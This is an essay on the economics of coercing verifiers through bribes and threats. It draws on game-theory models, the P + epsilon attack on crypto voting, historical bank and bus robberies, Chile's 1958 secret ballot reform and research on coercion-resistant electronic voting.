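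Only 45 students played officials in each version, and the number making demands fell from 17 to 11, then rose back to 17. The change in reporting is more convincing. The game also involves an official extorting a citizen, whereas the plant and its inspector would be colluding at the public's expense. Abbink and colleagues point out that sparing the briber made corrupt deals more frequent in an earlier experiment on collusive bribes by Engel, Görg and Yu. Leniency may therefore be a poor remedy for the plant's bribes even without threats.

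### Who takes the job

Threats can also change who becomes an inspector. In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, people apply for a public post if it is worth at least what they could earn elsewhere, and the recruiter picks the ablest applicant. With bribes alone, the agency can hire an inspector who would earn 100 in private work. The earlier combination of a bribe of 10 and a threat of 20 cuts the value of the job to 80, so the agency gets someone who would earn 80 in private work. It can attract the better candidates again by paying 120, but the new inspector will sign the same false report, because the higher wage is worth the same to her whether she signs or refuses.

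Dal Bó and colleagues add that weaker officials may enforce the law less well, which makes threats easier to carry out and drives away more able candidates. But they measure ability by private earnings and assume everyone minds a threat equally. A dangerous post might also attract unusually brave people, or people who already work for the cartel.

In 2002, Mario Blejer asked for legal immunity partly because he could not attract distinguished professionals to the board of Argentina's central bank, which had two empty seats. Immunity protects honest officials from false accusations, but it also protects corrupt officials from true ones. Dal Bó and colleagues analyse this trade-off by assuming that the courts catch a share θ of bribed officials and throw out the same share of false accusations.

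Suppose an official has a wage of 100 and a moral cost of 10 for corruption, and a group threatens her with a lawsuit that would do her 20 of harm. If she takes a bribe and the courts catch her, she loses both the wage and the bribe. With weak courts (θ = 10%), the group needs a bribe of only about 2, because the courts will probably uphold a false accusation and reject a true one. With strong courts (θ = 60%), it needs 155. With full immunity, it needs 10 in both cases, because nobody can catch or sue her. For a threat of this size, immunity raises the bribe needed only if θ is below about 15%.

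Courts may be good at dismissing false accusations and bad at catching bribery, or the reverse, so a single θ is a crude measure of court quality. There can be a case for immunity even when courts are good, because it leads active groups to make weaker threats and more capable people to apply, though it also increases corruption. However, immunity protects officials only against legal harassment.

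### Guards and armoured cars

When Colombia's judicial employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests, armoured cars, escort motorcycles and metal detectors rather than better pay. The model supports their choice. When half of officials are able to comply, making either retaliation or bribes four times as expensive has the same effect on corruption, reducing the share of groups that act from 75% to 60%. But more expensive retaliation also lowers the best threat from 0.5 to 0.2 and the average official's loss from 0.375 to 0.12, whereas more expensive bribes raise the best threat to 0.8.

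But protection can lead to more attacks at first. Lessing describes the early 1980s in Colombia as a "coerced peace", in which officials were too afraid of Escobar to prosecute him. Later in the decade, protective measures encouraged some of them to go after him, and Lessing thinks this may have contributed to the wave of murders of judges that followed. If he is right, the judges died partly because they no longer gave in to threats and their protection was too weak to keep them alive.

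Guards cannot stop a lawsuit or keep an audit client from leaving. The agency also has to keep protecting the inspector after she files her report, because a manager who can wait until the guards leave can still make a believable threat.

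## When is a threat expensive, and when is a bribe free?

The inspector may ignore the manager's threat to burn her car, because he would gain nothing by doing it after she had reported him. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) showed that someone who would lose by carrying out a threat, and cannot commit to it, gets no money from his victim. The manager may therefore have to spend a lot beforehand to make the inspector believe him.

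### What it costs to be believed

The manager could pay for the means of violence in advance. Konrad and Skaperdas (1997), in *Credible threats in extortion*, modelled a gang that invests before it approaches anyone, while its potential victims are unsure how much it has invested. When there are few potential victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion. When there are many, every equilibrium has extortion and some violence. For example, if it costs 500 to keep thugs on call and each clean report saves the plant 60, threats don't pay for themselves until there are nine inspectors to frighten. Extortion therefore makes little financial sense for a plant with one inspector but good sense for a cartel that deals with hundreds of judges.

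A record of past punishments can also make threats believable. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a pressure group that approaches officials one at a time, each of whom has seen how it treated the earlier ones. The officials suspect the group may be "tough", meaning that it punishes every refusal, even at a loss to itself. An ordinary group would rather not punish anyone, but if it lets one refusal pass, everyone learns it is ordinary, and every later official demands the full bribe.

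In one of the paper's examples, complying costs each of ten officials 3, and a punishment costs the group 1 and does 1.3 of harm. Suppose the officials initially think there is a one in ten chance that the group is tough. By the paper's formulas, the first six then accept 1.7 each, and the last four ask for 2.11, 2.61, 2.83 and 2.87 because the group has less future business left to protect. The group pays about 20.6 in total instead of 30. If the first official refused, punishing him would cost the group 1, while letting him off would cost it about 8 in lost discounts.

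Nobody refuses in that example, so the group never has to punish anyone. If one official in ten refuses no matter what, the group expects to spend 1.63 on each of the first six, including punishments, compared with 2.7 if it only bribed. Dal Bó and colleagues also find that a group can save something with as few as two officials. Konrad and Skaperdas's gang needs many victims because it has to spend to make its threats credible, whereas here the officials are suspicious from the start.

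Dal Bó and colleagues apply their model to Thomas Maloney, a Cook County judge who took bribes from defendants. The legal scholar Ian Ayres argued that Maloney had a reason to give harsh sentences to defendants who did not pay, so that later ones would pay more. Richard Posner, another judge, replied that having this incentive did not mean Maloney had acted on it. Dal Bó and colleagues say their model settles the debate in Ayres's favour, but it shows only that the incentive existed. Maloney may also have been harsh to avoid looking corrupt, as Ayres pointed out.

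To build such a record, the threatener has to know whom to punish. If one inspector visits the plant and the agency then fines it, the manager can be fairly sure who reported him. If five inspectors vote in secret and the plant loses by three votes to two, the manager can only punish all five, including the two who obeyed him, or punish no one.

A threatener may not need a reputation if he can do harm in small steps. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, show that an aggressor who can take a visible step with a small chance of starting a war can extract a stream of payments, even if war would hurt both sides and he cannot commit to anything. They expect the same result when the harm itself can be divided into small parts. A boss who can impose small penalties has more power over a worker than one who can only fire him. A manager who can make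 the inspector's life slightly worse each week may be more believable than one who can only burn her car. But Schwarz and Sonin also find that the victim pays nothing if the blackmailer can hurt her only a fixed number of times.

### Threats backed by anger

People sometimes carry out threats at a loss because they are angry. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith tested this in *Credible Threats* (2025) with 294 participants playing for real money. In one version of their game, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab, which gives her $17 and leaves him $3. If she grabs, he can accept the $3 or punish her by reducing both payoffs to zero. A player who cared only about money would always accept, so the first player would always grab.

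Dufwenberg and colleagues assume that people become frustrated when they get less than they expected, and that frustration makes them want to hurt whoever caused it. If the second player expected the first player to grab, he isn't disappointed by the $3 and takes it. But if he threatened her and expected the threat to work, he gets $10 less than he expected and may prefer to punish her. Making the threat raises his expectations, which makes him more likely to carry it out.

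Each participant played 20 rounds, with a new partner each time so that nobody could build a reputation. In half of the sessions, the second player could send a message first. In the basic game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% of the time after any other message. When first players grabbed instead, second players who had made a threat punished them 43% of the time, and those who had sent another message did so 18% of the time. Second players made 401 threats and carried out 59, so about six threats in seven cost them nothing.

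The second players chose whether to threaten, so part of the difference in punishment may come from their being angrier in the rounds when they did. Comparing each person with himself gives the same pattern, so it is unlikely that the threats simply came from vindictive people. The effect also depended on the stakes. In the sessions with messages, 85% of first players shared when punishing cost $1, but only 25% did when it cost $5, though in that version sharing also left them with $5 instead of $9. People who give up a few dollars in anger might not risk prison, so the result makes it more believable that a furious manager would file a spiteful complaint, but is much weaker evidence that he would commit arson.

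Someone who does not carry out a threat may find it harder to frighten people later. *Paying for Power*, a field experiment on customers behind on their payments, found that those first visited by a linesman did not respond to later attempts to collect, while customers who had not met one reduced their arrears. The gap narrowed when linesmen had to follow up on their threats.

### The promise inside a threat

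The inspector must also believe that the manager will leave her alone if she obeys. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion between states, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise of restraint less believable. Myerson adds that weak countries have more trouble convincing others that they will fight, while strong countries have more trouble convincing others that they will hold back. A company that can ruin an inspector whenever it likes has the same trouble convincing her that it will hold back.

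The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is an extreme example. Hackers encrypted the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid, a total of $95,000. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* attributes this to victims' doubts that they would get their files back, and the hackers did make little effort to restore them. Some victims presumably had backups or did not need the files, so these doubts probably explain only part of the low payment rate.

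The inspector may also expect the manager to come back next year with another demand. Suppose he threatens her with a harm of 100, which he can inflict only once, and each false report does her a harm of 30. She gives in if she expects one demand, but if she expects five, obeying would do her a total harm of 150, so she does better to refuse at once and suffer the 100. Signing the first false report also gives him something else to use against her. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* describes the same fear among governments accused of having secret weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein tried not to reveal more than he thought his opponents already knew, and he stopped making concessions once he concluded that nothing would get the sanctions lifted.

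But repeated demands can make the threatener's restraint more believable. Shavell and Spier consider a threatener who would gain by carrying out his threat, such as a blackmailer who could sell the victim's secret to a newspaper. If there is a known last payment, the blackmailer has no reason to stay quiet after receiving it, so the victim does not make it. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier payment, so the victim never pays. If payments can go on indefinitely, the blackmailer may keep quiet to receive the next one. Schwarz and Sonin give the example of medieval cities that bought peace from stronger neighbours with yearly payments.

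A city can keep each payment small enough that the total is less than it would lose in a war, but an inspector can't divide a false report into smaller parts. If the manager will need her again next year, that can reassure her that he will leave her alone, but she loses another 30 with each further report. His threat is most likely to work when he needs only a few reports and has some other reason to leave her alone afterwards, such as fear of the police.

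### Buying a committee for almost nothing

Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that five inspectors can be cheaper to bribe than one, and that the briber may end up paying nothing. This works only if the briber can pay more for a vote that decides the outcome than for one that does not.

Suppose that a panel of five votes on whether to clear the chemical plant, and three votes are enough. Each member would lose 30 if the panel wrongly cleared it, perhaps because they all live by the river. The manager promises each of them 1 for voting to clear the plant, plus another 30 if that vote turns out to be decisive. A member's payoff then depends on how the other four vote:

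| Other members voting to clear | Her payoff if she votes against | Her payoff if she votes to clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | −30 | −29 |

If fewer than two others vote to clear the plant, it fails whatever she does, so she may as well take the 1. If exactly two do, her vote decides the outcome, and the extra 30 makes up for the pollution. If three or four do, the river is polluted however she votes. She is therefore always better off by 1 if she votes to clear, and the same is true of the other inspectors. All five vote to clear, so no single vote is decisive, and the manager owes them 5 in total for a decision that does them 150 worth of harm. Bribing a single inspector with the same interest in the river would have cost him 30.

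The members can't escape by talking it over, because each still gains by breaking any agreement to vote against clearing the plant. They could escape with an enforceable contract, such as one that makes anyone who votes to clear the plant pay the others. Dal Bó's 2004 version of *Bribing Voters* also works out how other rule changes affect the price. If votes are secret, the manager can reward only the outcome, and he has to promise three members a little over 30 each, or about 90 in total. If clearing the plant takes a unanimous vote, every vote is decisive and he needs 150. But unanimity also lets one mistaken or stubborn member keep an honest plant closed, and it does little against threats, since threatening five members costs the manager no more than threatening one if they all obey.

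Pivotal bribes, as Dal Bó calls them, are nearly free only if members object to clearing the plant because they care about the result and not about their own part in it. The inspector in the earlier examples loses 30, through her conscience and the risk of getting caught, whenever she signs a false report. If all five members were like her and had no other stake in the result, the manager would have to pay three of them 30 each, which is three times what one inspector would cost.

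Pivotal bribes are therefore unlikely to work well on professional auditors, whose names are on their reports. They are also complicated to explain to five people in secret. A cruder version seems to have been tried. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses testimony that the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, when bribing jurors, tried to convince them that he had already bought the rest of the jury. A juror who believes this thinks her vote will hardly matter, so she accepts less for it.

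### The P + epsilon attack

SchellingCoin was a proposal for settling facts by vote on a computer network, with a reward *P* for everyone who votes with the majority. If voters expect each other to tell the truth, each of them earns *P* by telling it too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described a way to break this system, which he credited to Andrew Miller. In the attack, as Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, explains it, someone promises to pay *P* plus a small amount ε to everyone who votes for the falsehood, but only if the truth wins. With *P* = 10 and ε = 1, the payoffs are:

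| | Vote for the truth | Vote for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the truth | 10 | 11 instead of 0 |
| Most others vote for the falsehood | 0 | 10 |

Voting for the falsehood now pays better however the majority votes. If everyone votes for it, it wins and the attacker owes nothing. As with pivotal bribes, his promise prevents the situation in which he would have to pay. Voters don't need to expect the attack to succeed, because he bears the risk of failure.

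Buterin argued that the same attack could work against Bitcoin. Miners, who maintain its public record of transactions, at the time earned 25 bitcoins for extending the version of the record that won and nothing for extending a version that lost. An attacker could promise anyone who extended his false version 25.01 bitcoins, to be paid only if that version lost. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman (2023) found that bribing many small miners can be cheaper than earlier work had suggested, because each miner barely affects the result and bears little of the damage.

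The attacker still has to make his promise to pay believable. On one network, a program can pay the bribe automatically once it has proof that the recipient did as asked, so neither side has to trust the other (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025).

Some readers doubted that the attack would work. DanielVarga (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, described a version with 99 players in which everyone also loses 1 if the falsehood wins. A commenter, Woett, pointed out that 50 votes for the truth and 49 for the falsehood would also be an equilibrium. Each of the 50 gets 10 and would get 9 by switching, while each of the 49 gets 11 and would get 10 by switching. The attack would fail, and the attacker would owe 539. Buterin replied that such a fine balance could not survive the confusion and mistakes of a large crowd. That seems right for thousands of anonymous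 voters, but much less so for a panel of five who know one another.

Voters could also try to collect the attacker's money by each voting for the falsehood with a probability just under one half. Buterin objects that if voting for the falsehood pays a voter more than voting for the truth, she earns even more by always voting for it. The plan therefore works only if voters resist that temptation or can bind themselves to the agreed probability.

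Another proposal makes voters put down large deposits, which those in the minority lose when the vote is close. The attacker must then promise more than the deposit and convince voters that he has the money, though he still pays nothing if he succeeds. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* mentions paying voters in a token that would presumably lose value if people learned the vote was corrupt, which gives voters a stake in an honest result. Buterin acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived despite the flaw, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic to make an attacker unsure of success.

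### When the payment falls due

What these methods cost depends on whether the targets comply:

| Method | Owed if everyone complies | Owed if some or all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe of 30 to one inspector | 30 | 0 |
| Threat against one inspector | 0 | The cost of carrying it out |
| Pivotal bribes to a panel of five | 5 | Up to 93, if exactly three comply |
| P + epsilon attack on 99 voters | 0 | Up to 539, if 49 comply |

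Influence is cheap when the influencer has to pay little or nothing if the targets comply, and few of them refuse. Threats usually meet the first condition, unlike most bribes. But a gang that has to keep thugs on call pays them even when everyone obeys, and a briber who promises to pay only for decisive votes can corrupt a whole panel for almost nothing.

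## How can tying the verifier's hands take away the point of a threat?

The manager avoids having to carry out his threat only if the inspector obeys, and she can obey only while she can still change her report. If she has already filed it, he gains nothing by threatening her. Schelling considered acting before anyone can threaten you to be the best defence against a threat. An inspector can do this by sending in her findings from the riverbank, before she meets the manager.

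The verifier can't always finish so soon, since a laboratory may need a week to confirm the solvent. Schelling's next best defence is to be already committed to acting. She can sometimes do this by taking an early step that makes the rest follow, such as posting a sample to a laboratory that reports straight to the agency. She could also make herself unreachable, or insure her car so well that she no longer minds losing it. But she has to do these things before the manager commits himself to the threat. Once he has, Schelling wrote, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town".

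Several of Schelling's examples concern verifiers. Police officers carried numbered tickets that they could not erase, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver had nothing left to concede. At Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors could not change a recorded grade. He also mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock, the mandatory secret ballot, and time locks, which keep a bank vault shut until a set hour even for someone with the combination.

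Bus robberies provide some evidence that this works. In the late 1960s, many American cities stopped bus drivers from giving change and had passengers drop the exact fare into a safe on board. Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson (1974), in *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime*, cite a study of 15 cities in which monthly bus robberies fell by an average of 98%. In New York they fell from 67 a month to seven or fewer.

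In Santiago, Chile, bus drivers kept fares in an open box, and their pay depended on how much they collected. Domínguez (2020), in *How Potential Offenders and Victims Interact*, studied what happened when bus companies switched to fixed salaries, which gave drivers less reason to resist robbers. Cash robberies rose, though robbers chose less violent weapons. When cards replaced cash in 2007, robberies fell sharply, but other parts of the transport system changed at the same time, and there was no longer any cash to steal. The American safes are a better test because they left the money on the bus and removed only the driver's ability to hand it over.

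### Three conditions

Suppose a clean report saves the plant 60 and signing it falsely leaves the inspector 30 worse off. The manager can threaten her with a harm of 40, and she believes he would inflict it, though doing so would leave him 10 worse off. Before he calls, she can lock her finding so that it reaches the agency whatever she does later. Each pair of numbers in the game tree below gives her payoff and then the plant's. The plant's payoff is 0 if it is fined and there is no retaliation.

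- She locks her finding.
  - The manager leaves her alone: 100, 0.
  - He threatens her, the finding arrives anyway, and he retaliates: 60, −10.
- She does not lock it.
  - The manager leaves her alone and she reports the solvent: 100, 0.
  - He threatens her.
    - She signs the clean report: 70, 60.
    - She reports the solvent and he retaliates: 60, −10.

If the verifier has not locked her finding, she gives in to a threat because 70 is better than 60, so the manager threatens her. If she has locked it, he can only choose between 0 and −10, so he leaves her alone. She therefore locks it and keeps her 100. This works only if the lock is in place before the threat, she cannot undo it, and the manager knows about it.

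| Situation | Outcome | Inspector | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | No threat, honest report | 100 | 0 |
| The threat comes before the lock | False report | 70 | 60 |
| She can undo the lock | False report | 70 | 60 |
| The manager does not know of the lock | Honest report, retaliation | 60 | −10 |

If the manager calls before the verifier locks her finding, locking it means defying him, so she doesn't do it. New York police officers face this early pressure from "courtesy cards", which officers give to friends and relatives to help them get out of traffic stops. A ticket that nobody can erase doesn't help an officer if the driver shows him the card before he starts writing.

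If the verifier can undo the lock, the manager will threaten her until she does. Making it risky to undo is not enough, because he can offset the risk with a bigger threat, just as he can offset a reward for honesty. New York's tickets could be undone by 2011, when Bronx prosecutors charged officers with making tickets disappear, partly by defacing them, according to WNYC's *Ticket-Fixing Officers Say They Just Followed Supervisors' Example* (2011). Hays and Long (2011) reported that the police had by then installed a computer system that made tampering much harder. These officers were mostly doing favours, but an officer who can erase a ticket as a favour can also be threatened into erasing one.

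A time lock can protect a bank's money without protecting the cashier if robbers don't know about the lock, as a robbery in 1875 shows. *The perilous lives of Great Barrington's 49th Regiment volunteers*, in The Berkshire Edge, says that a Massachusetts bank fitted a time lock on a Tuesday. That Friday night, eight masked men broke into the home of the cashier, Frederick Deland, and seized his family. They marched him to the bank, where he worked the combination, but the bolts did not move. The robbers tied up the family and left with a few bonds from a desk. "Our family were the only sufferers," Deland wrote to his uncle. His father, who was already ill, died within a month. *Short-lived time lock companies* says that banks advertised their time locks prominently to deter robbers.

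A threat can lose its point even if the manager isn't certain that the inspector has locked her finding. If he puts the chance at *r*, a threat earns him 60(1 − *r*) − 10*r* on average, so he has no reason to make one once *r* is above 6/7, or about 86%. He needs to be less certain if he would lose more by retaliating. With a loss of 60 instead of 10, the threshold falls to one half.

### Why a corrupt verifier would object

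Bribing an inspector over a locked finding is as pointless as threatening one, because the inspector has nothing left to sell. Schelling pointed out that the secret ballot protects a voter who fears coercion but is a nuisance to one who would like to sell his vote. New York's officers resented losing the power to undo a ticket. Many told WNYC that since writing a ticket was up to them, cancelling it should be too. DNAinfo (2011) reported that when the accused officers appeared in court, their union handed out placards calling ticket-fixing a "courtesy" rather than a crime.

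The agency therefore shouldn't let inspectors choose whether to lock their findings. An honest inspector who expects only threats will lock hers, because that leaves her with 100 instead of 70, but a corrupt one who expects a bribe of 50 won't, because signing the false report would leave her with 120. The manager can also threaten an honest inspector in advance to stop her from locking her finding.

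Being able to bind oneself can even make a person easier to threaten. In one of Schelling's games, a player who can commit himself is worse off, because his opponent can threaten him until he commits to giving in. If an inspector could lock her report before visiting the plant, the manager could threaten her into locking a clean one. The agency could prevent this by locking the laboratory's result rather than her conclusion.

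### Moving the pressure to somebody else

Tying the verifier's hands often requires someone else to enforce the commitment. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party has every reason to accept, because if he refuses, the seller will sell for $16,000 and he will get nothing. Schelling concluded that most commitments by contract move the negotiation to someone else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or have less reason to give in. Betting with many people would help, because the seller would have to deal with all of them.

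If the inspector cannot change her finding, the manager may threaten the laboratory technician or the clerk who receives the result. This restriction can still be worthwhile if the new target has guards or if the manager doesn't know who the target is.

Under Yale College's current rule, in *Changing Term Grades and Grading Disputes*, a recorded grade is final unless it was a clerical error, and an instructor who wants any other exception must petition a committee. The committee may not consider a student's own petition for a change of grade. A student could still frighten an instructor into petitioning, but would also need the committee to agree.

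Threateners may also look for other victims. After New York introduced exact fares on its buses, the annual growth in subway robberies rose from 46% to 92%. Subway robberies returned to their earlier trend rather than rising above it, so Chaiken and colleagues think that some subway robbers had switched to buses in 1968 and then went back. Even so, the safes seem to have protected bus drivers partly by shifting robberies to people in the subway.

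### Mistakes

A verifier who cannot change her report under pressure also cannot fix a mistake in it. The inspector may lock her finding and then learn that the solvent came from another plant upstream. Bankers had a similar worry about time locks. According to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*, they were reluctant to buy a lock that kept out "friend as well as foe" until robbers began kidnapping bank managers in the late 1860s.

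Exceptions that let verifiers correct mistakes can give people a reason to threaten them again. New York's police manual allowed officers to void tickets, and the officers who defended ticket-fixing cited that rule. A better exception would let the inspector add a correction without erasing the original. The manager could still frighten her into adding one, but the agency would see both versions and could take a new sample from the river.

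### When the manager retaliates anyway

The inspector's commitment does not prevent the harm if the manager has committed himself too. Suppose he has paid someone to burn her car if the agency opens an investigation, and he can't call it off. If she has already sent her finding, the car burns, though neither wanted this. Schelling notes that the risk of both sides committing at once may discourage each from doing so. But an inspector whose agency locks every finding can't choose whether to commit, so only the manager can hold back.

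A manager who wants revenge may not care that retaliation is pointless. If hurting the inspector is worth 15 to him and he loses 10 by doing it, he will do it whether or not he threatened her first. A death at a bank in Dexter, Maine, in 1878 may be an example. The New England Historical Society's *Suicide or Murder* retells one account in which robbers had bribed the treasurer, John Barron, to let them into the vault. He changed his mind and told them that it was on a timer. They beat him, gagged him and left him to die between the vault's doors. If this account is true, the timer kept both the bribe and the threat from working but did not save Barron. Many people in Dexter believed that he had killed himself, though, so the case is weak evidence.

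Retaliation can also be worthwhile if it frightens later inspectors into signing false reports. Locking every inspector's findings removes that reason to retaliate, but the person making the threats may still want to frighten inspectors out of visiting the plant.

Mathew Bianchi, a New York police officer, claimed in a lawsuit reported by Newsday that his superiors had repeatedly reprimanded him for ticketing drivers who showed courtesy cards. In 2022 he ticketed a friend of the department's highest-ranking uniformed officer, and he said the department soon moved him from the traffic unit to night patrols. The city settled for $175,000 without changing how officers use the cards, according to Fortune (2024). The settlement doesn't prove his account, but other officers could reasonably conclude that honouring the cards is safer.

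### Announcing the defence

Tabatabaei, Jamroga and Ryan argue in *Preventing Coercion in E-Voting* that an authority should decide in advance how to protect its verifiers and announce its decision, rather than keep its methods secret or adapt them to each new threat. In their model, an election authority decides whether to pay for ballot privacy, and a coercer decides whether to approach enough voters to change the result.

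The paper leaves the payoffs general, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose society loses 100 if an election is stolen, any attempt at coercion does a further 20 of damage, and privacy, which makes coercion impossible, costs 40. The coercer gains 50 if he changes the result and spends 10 on approaching voters. If each side has to guess what the other will do, the coercer tries 40% of the time, the authority sometimes goes without privacy to save money, and society loses 48 on average. If the authority publicly commits to privacy, the coercer gives up and society loses only the 40.

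The gain is larger when privacy can only make coercion more expensive. Without a commitment, the authority saves 40 by skipping privacy, regardless of what the coercer does. The coercer expects this and goes ahead, so society loses 120. If the authority announces a method that raises the coercer's total cost above 50, he stays away and society again loses 40. But if it pays for the same method in secret and he goes ahead anyway, society loses 160.

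Tabatabaei and colleagues call their work preliminary. Their model has only one coercer, who knows everyone's costs, and voters make no choices in it. It also treats bribes and threats as the same thing. The coercer pays for each voter he approaches, although a threat that works may cost him almost nothing. Privacy can still deter him because it makes checking how people voted expensive, and he has to pay for checking even if they all obey. If threats cost nothing to make, checking has to cost him more than 50, instead of more than 40, to deter him.

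The coercer also has to believe the announcement. Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) showed that the advantage of committing first can disappear if the other side observes the commitment with even a slight error. If the coercer were sure that the authority had paid for privacy, he would dismiss any sign to the contrary as a mistake. The authority could then save the 40 without him noticing, and he would expect it to.

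Other theorists replied that the same game has another equilibrium, in which the authority keeps nearly all of its advantage. Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, found that the advantage could still disappear under most of the learning processes they studied. But in the experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. The problem he identified is also less serious for an inspector who would report honestly if nobody threatened her, because she gains little by only pretending to lock her finding.

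## Does hiding who the verifier is work?

Locking a finding does not hide who made it, so a manager who wants revenge still knows whom to attack. The agency could hide the verifiers' names, or it could have several verifiers vote in secret, so that the manager knows their names but not how each of them voted.

Schelling's example of the secret ballot shows how secrecy can hinder both bribes and threats. A voter can't prove how he voted, so someone who bribes or threatens him can't check whether he complied. But secrecy has to be compulsory. If voters could ask for a receipt, a landlord could order his tenants to bring him theirs and evict anyone who came back without one.

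Small details can also reveal how someone voted. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) describes French elections before 1913, when ballot papers often differed slightly in thickness, colour or size. Election officials could work out how people had voted and tell local notables, who were often the voters' landlords or employers.

### Landlords and votes in Chile

Before 1958, Chile's political parties issued their own ballot papers. Anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper, so it was fairly easy to find out how people voted. Large landowners registered their workers, taught them to sign their names because only literate people could vote, and went with them to the polls.

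Landowners had the most control over *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on their estates. An inquilino was usually better off than the migrant labourers he would have to join if the landowner threw him out. Baland and Robinson argue that landowners paid workers more than they had to so that the workers would work hard without constant supervision. Once a worker had a job worth keeping, the landowner could also use it to control his vote. A party could then buy the vote from the landowner for less than it would have cost to persuade the worker.

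A law of 31 May 1958 introduced a single official ballot listing every party. Landowners could still evict people, but they could no longer tell who had voted against their wishes.

Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. The right-wing parties, which the landowners supported, lost 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median, and 16.2 points in those with fewer. In 1957, the right's vote share was about 6 points higher where the ratio of inquilinos to voters was 14 points higher. By 1965 this difference had disappeared.

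Much else changed in those eight years. The number of voters grew, and the Christian Democrats began to win over the countryside. The results are also weaker when Baland and Robinson allow each province to have its own trend, which leaves only differences between municipalities in the same province. But in 1957 the right did not have the same advantage where other kinds of farm worker were numerous, which we would expect if landowners were controlling the inquilinos in particular. This is good evidence that secrecy can weaken a threat even when the person making it can do as much harm as before.

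### Appearing to obey

A voter at home has no polling booth to hide in, and her own computer may be able to prove how she voted. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, distinguish three properties that an online election might have:

- *Privacy*: someone who cannot interact with voters can guess a person's vote no better than he could from the final count alone.
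- *Receipt-freeness*: a voter cannot prove to anyone how she voted, even if she wants to.
- *Coercion-resistance*: someone who can give a voter orders and demand her secret keys still cannot tell whether she obeyed.

Receipt-freeness does not prevent all coercion, because a coercer may not need to know how someone voted. He can order a voter to stay away and check the list of people who took part. He can make her submit a random ballot, which helps him if most of her neighbours oppose his candidate. Or he can take her secret key and vote in her place.

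Juels and colleagues designed a scheme that resists all three attacks by letting a voter hand over a fake key:

1. When she registers, the election authority gives her a secret credential, in person or by post. It publishes an encrypted copy next to her name.
2. If a coercer demands the credential, she makes up a fake one. He cannot tell it from a real one.
3. He votes with the fake, or orders her to do so while he watches.
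4. Later, when he isn't watching, she votes with the real credential over a connection that hides who she is.
5. The authorities shuffle the encrypted ballots and compare their credentials with the published list without decrypting them. They count ballots with real credentials and discard the rest, and nobody learns which voter cast which ballot.

The coercer can see how many ballots the authorities discarded, but other people may have submitted fake ballots too. The authorities can also add some themselves.

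Juels and colleagues define coercion-resistance with an imagined coin toss that decides whether the voter obeys the coercer. If she obeys, she surrenders her real credential and does not vote. Otherwise, she hands over a fake credential and votes as she likes. The scheme is coercion-resistant if the coercer can guess the outcome of the toss hardly any better than someone who sees only the final vote count.

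This works only if the coercer does not intercept the credential at registration, watch the voter all the time, or control most of the people who count the votes. The original scheme also suits only small elections, because ten times as many voters require roughly a hundred times as much work.

Voters must not be able to write in names, either. A coercer could order someone to vote for a long string of random letters, then look for it in the published results. If it appeared, he would know that she had obeyed and wasted her vote. A panel of inspectors that published each member's reasons without names would have the same weakness, since the manager could tell a member to include a particular phrase.

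### Tools for the coercer

*Expanding the Toolbox*, by Finogina, Herranz and Rønne, shows how a coercer could control a voter without watching her, using technology built to keep people honest.

One of their attacks exploits a common way of checking that a voting device isn't cheating. The device encrypts the voter's choice and commits to the result. The voter then decides whether to cast or audit that ballot. If she audits it, the device reveals the random numbers it used, and she checks them on another machine before starting again with a new ballot. If she casts it, the numbers stay hidden, so she has no receipt.

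The coercer tells the voter to prepare a ballot for his candidate, post the device's commitment on Bitcoin's public record and wait for the next block of entries. She must audit the ballot and post the numbers if the block starts with a 0, or cast the ballot if it starts with a 1. If she has prepared a ballot for someone else, she has a one in two chance of exposing herself. He can raise this to nine in ten by requiring more audits, though an obedient voter would then need ten attempts on average to cast her vote. Without the public record, she could have prepared extra ballots in private and destroyed any evidence that didn't suit her.

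Another attack targets Civitas, a voting system based on the scheme of Juels and colleagues. A Civitas voter needs a secret key to make a fake credential. If a coercer can force her to register a public key whose secret key she doesn't know, she can't make a fake. He could keep the secret key in tamper-proof hardware, or give it to her inside a time-lock puzzle, which her computer needs a known amount of time to solve. He could also keep it in a smart contract, a program that runs on a shared network, if the contract keeps its data private.

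Voters who want to sell their votes can use some of the same tools to produce a receipt. A coercer gains more in one respect, because he can give the same instructions to thousands of people and check the evidence after the election. Some of the attacks catch only some disobedient voters, and others require him to estimate how fast the voters' computers are. Finogina and colleagues also describe changes that seem to protect two of the systems from their attacks. Still, they broke schemes that earlier researchers had considered safe, and conclude that the definitions of receipt-freeness and coercion-resistance need rewriting.

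### Secrecy on a small panel

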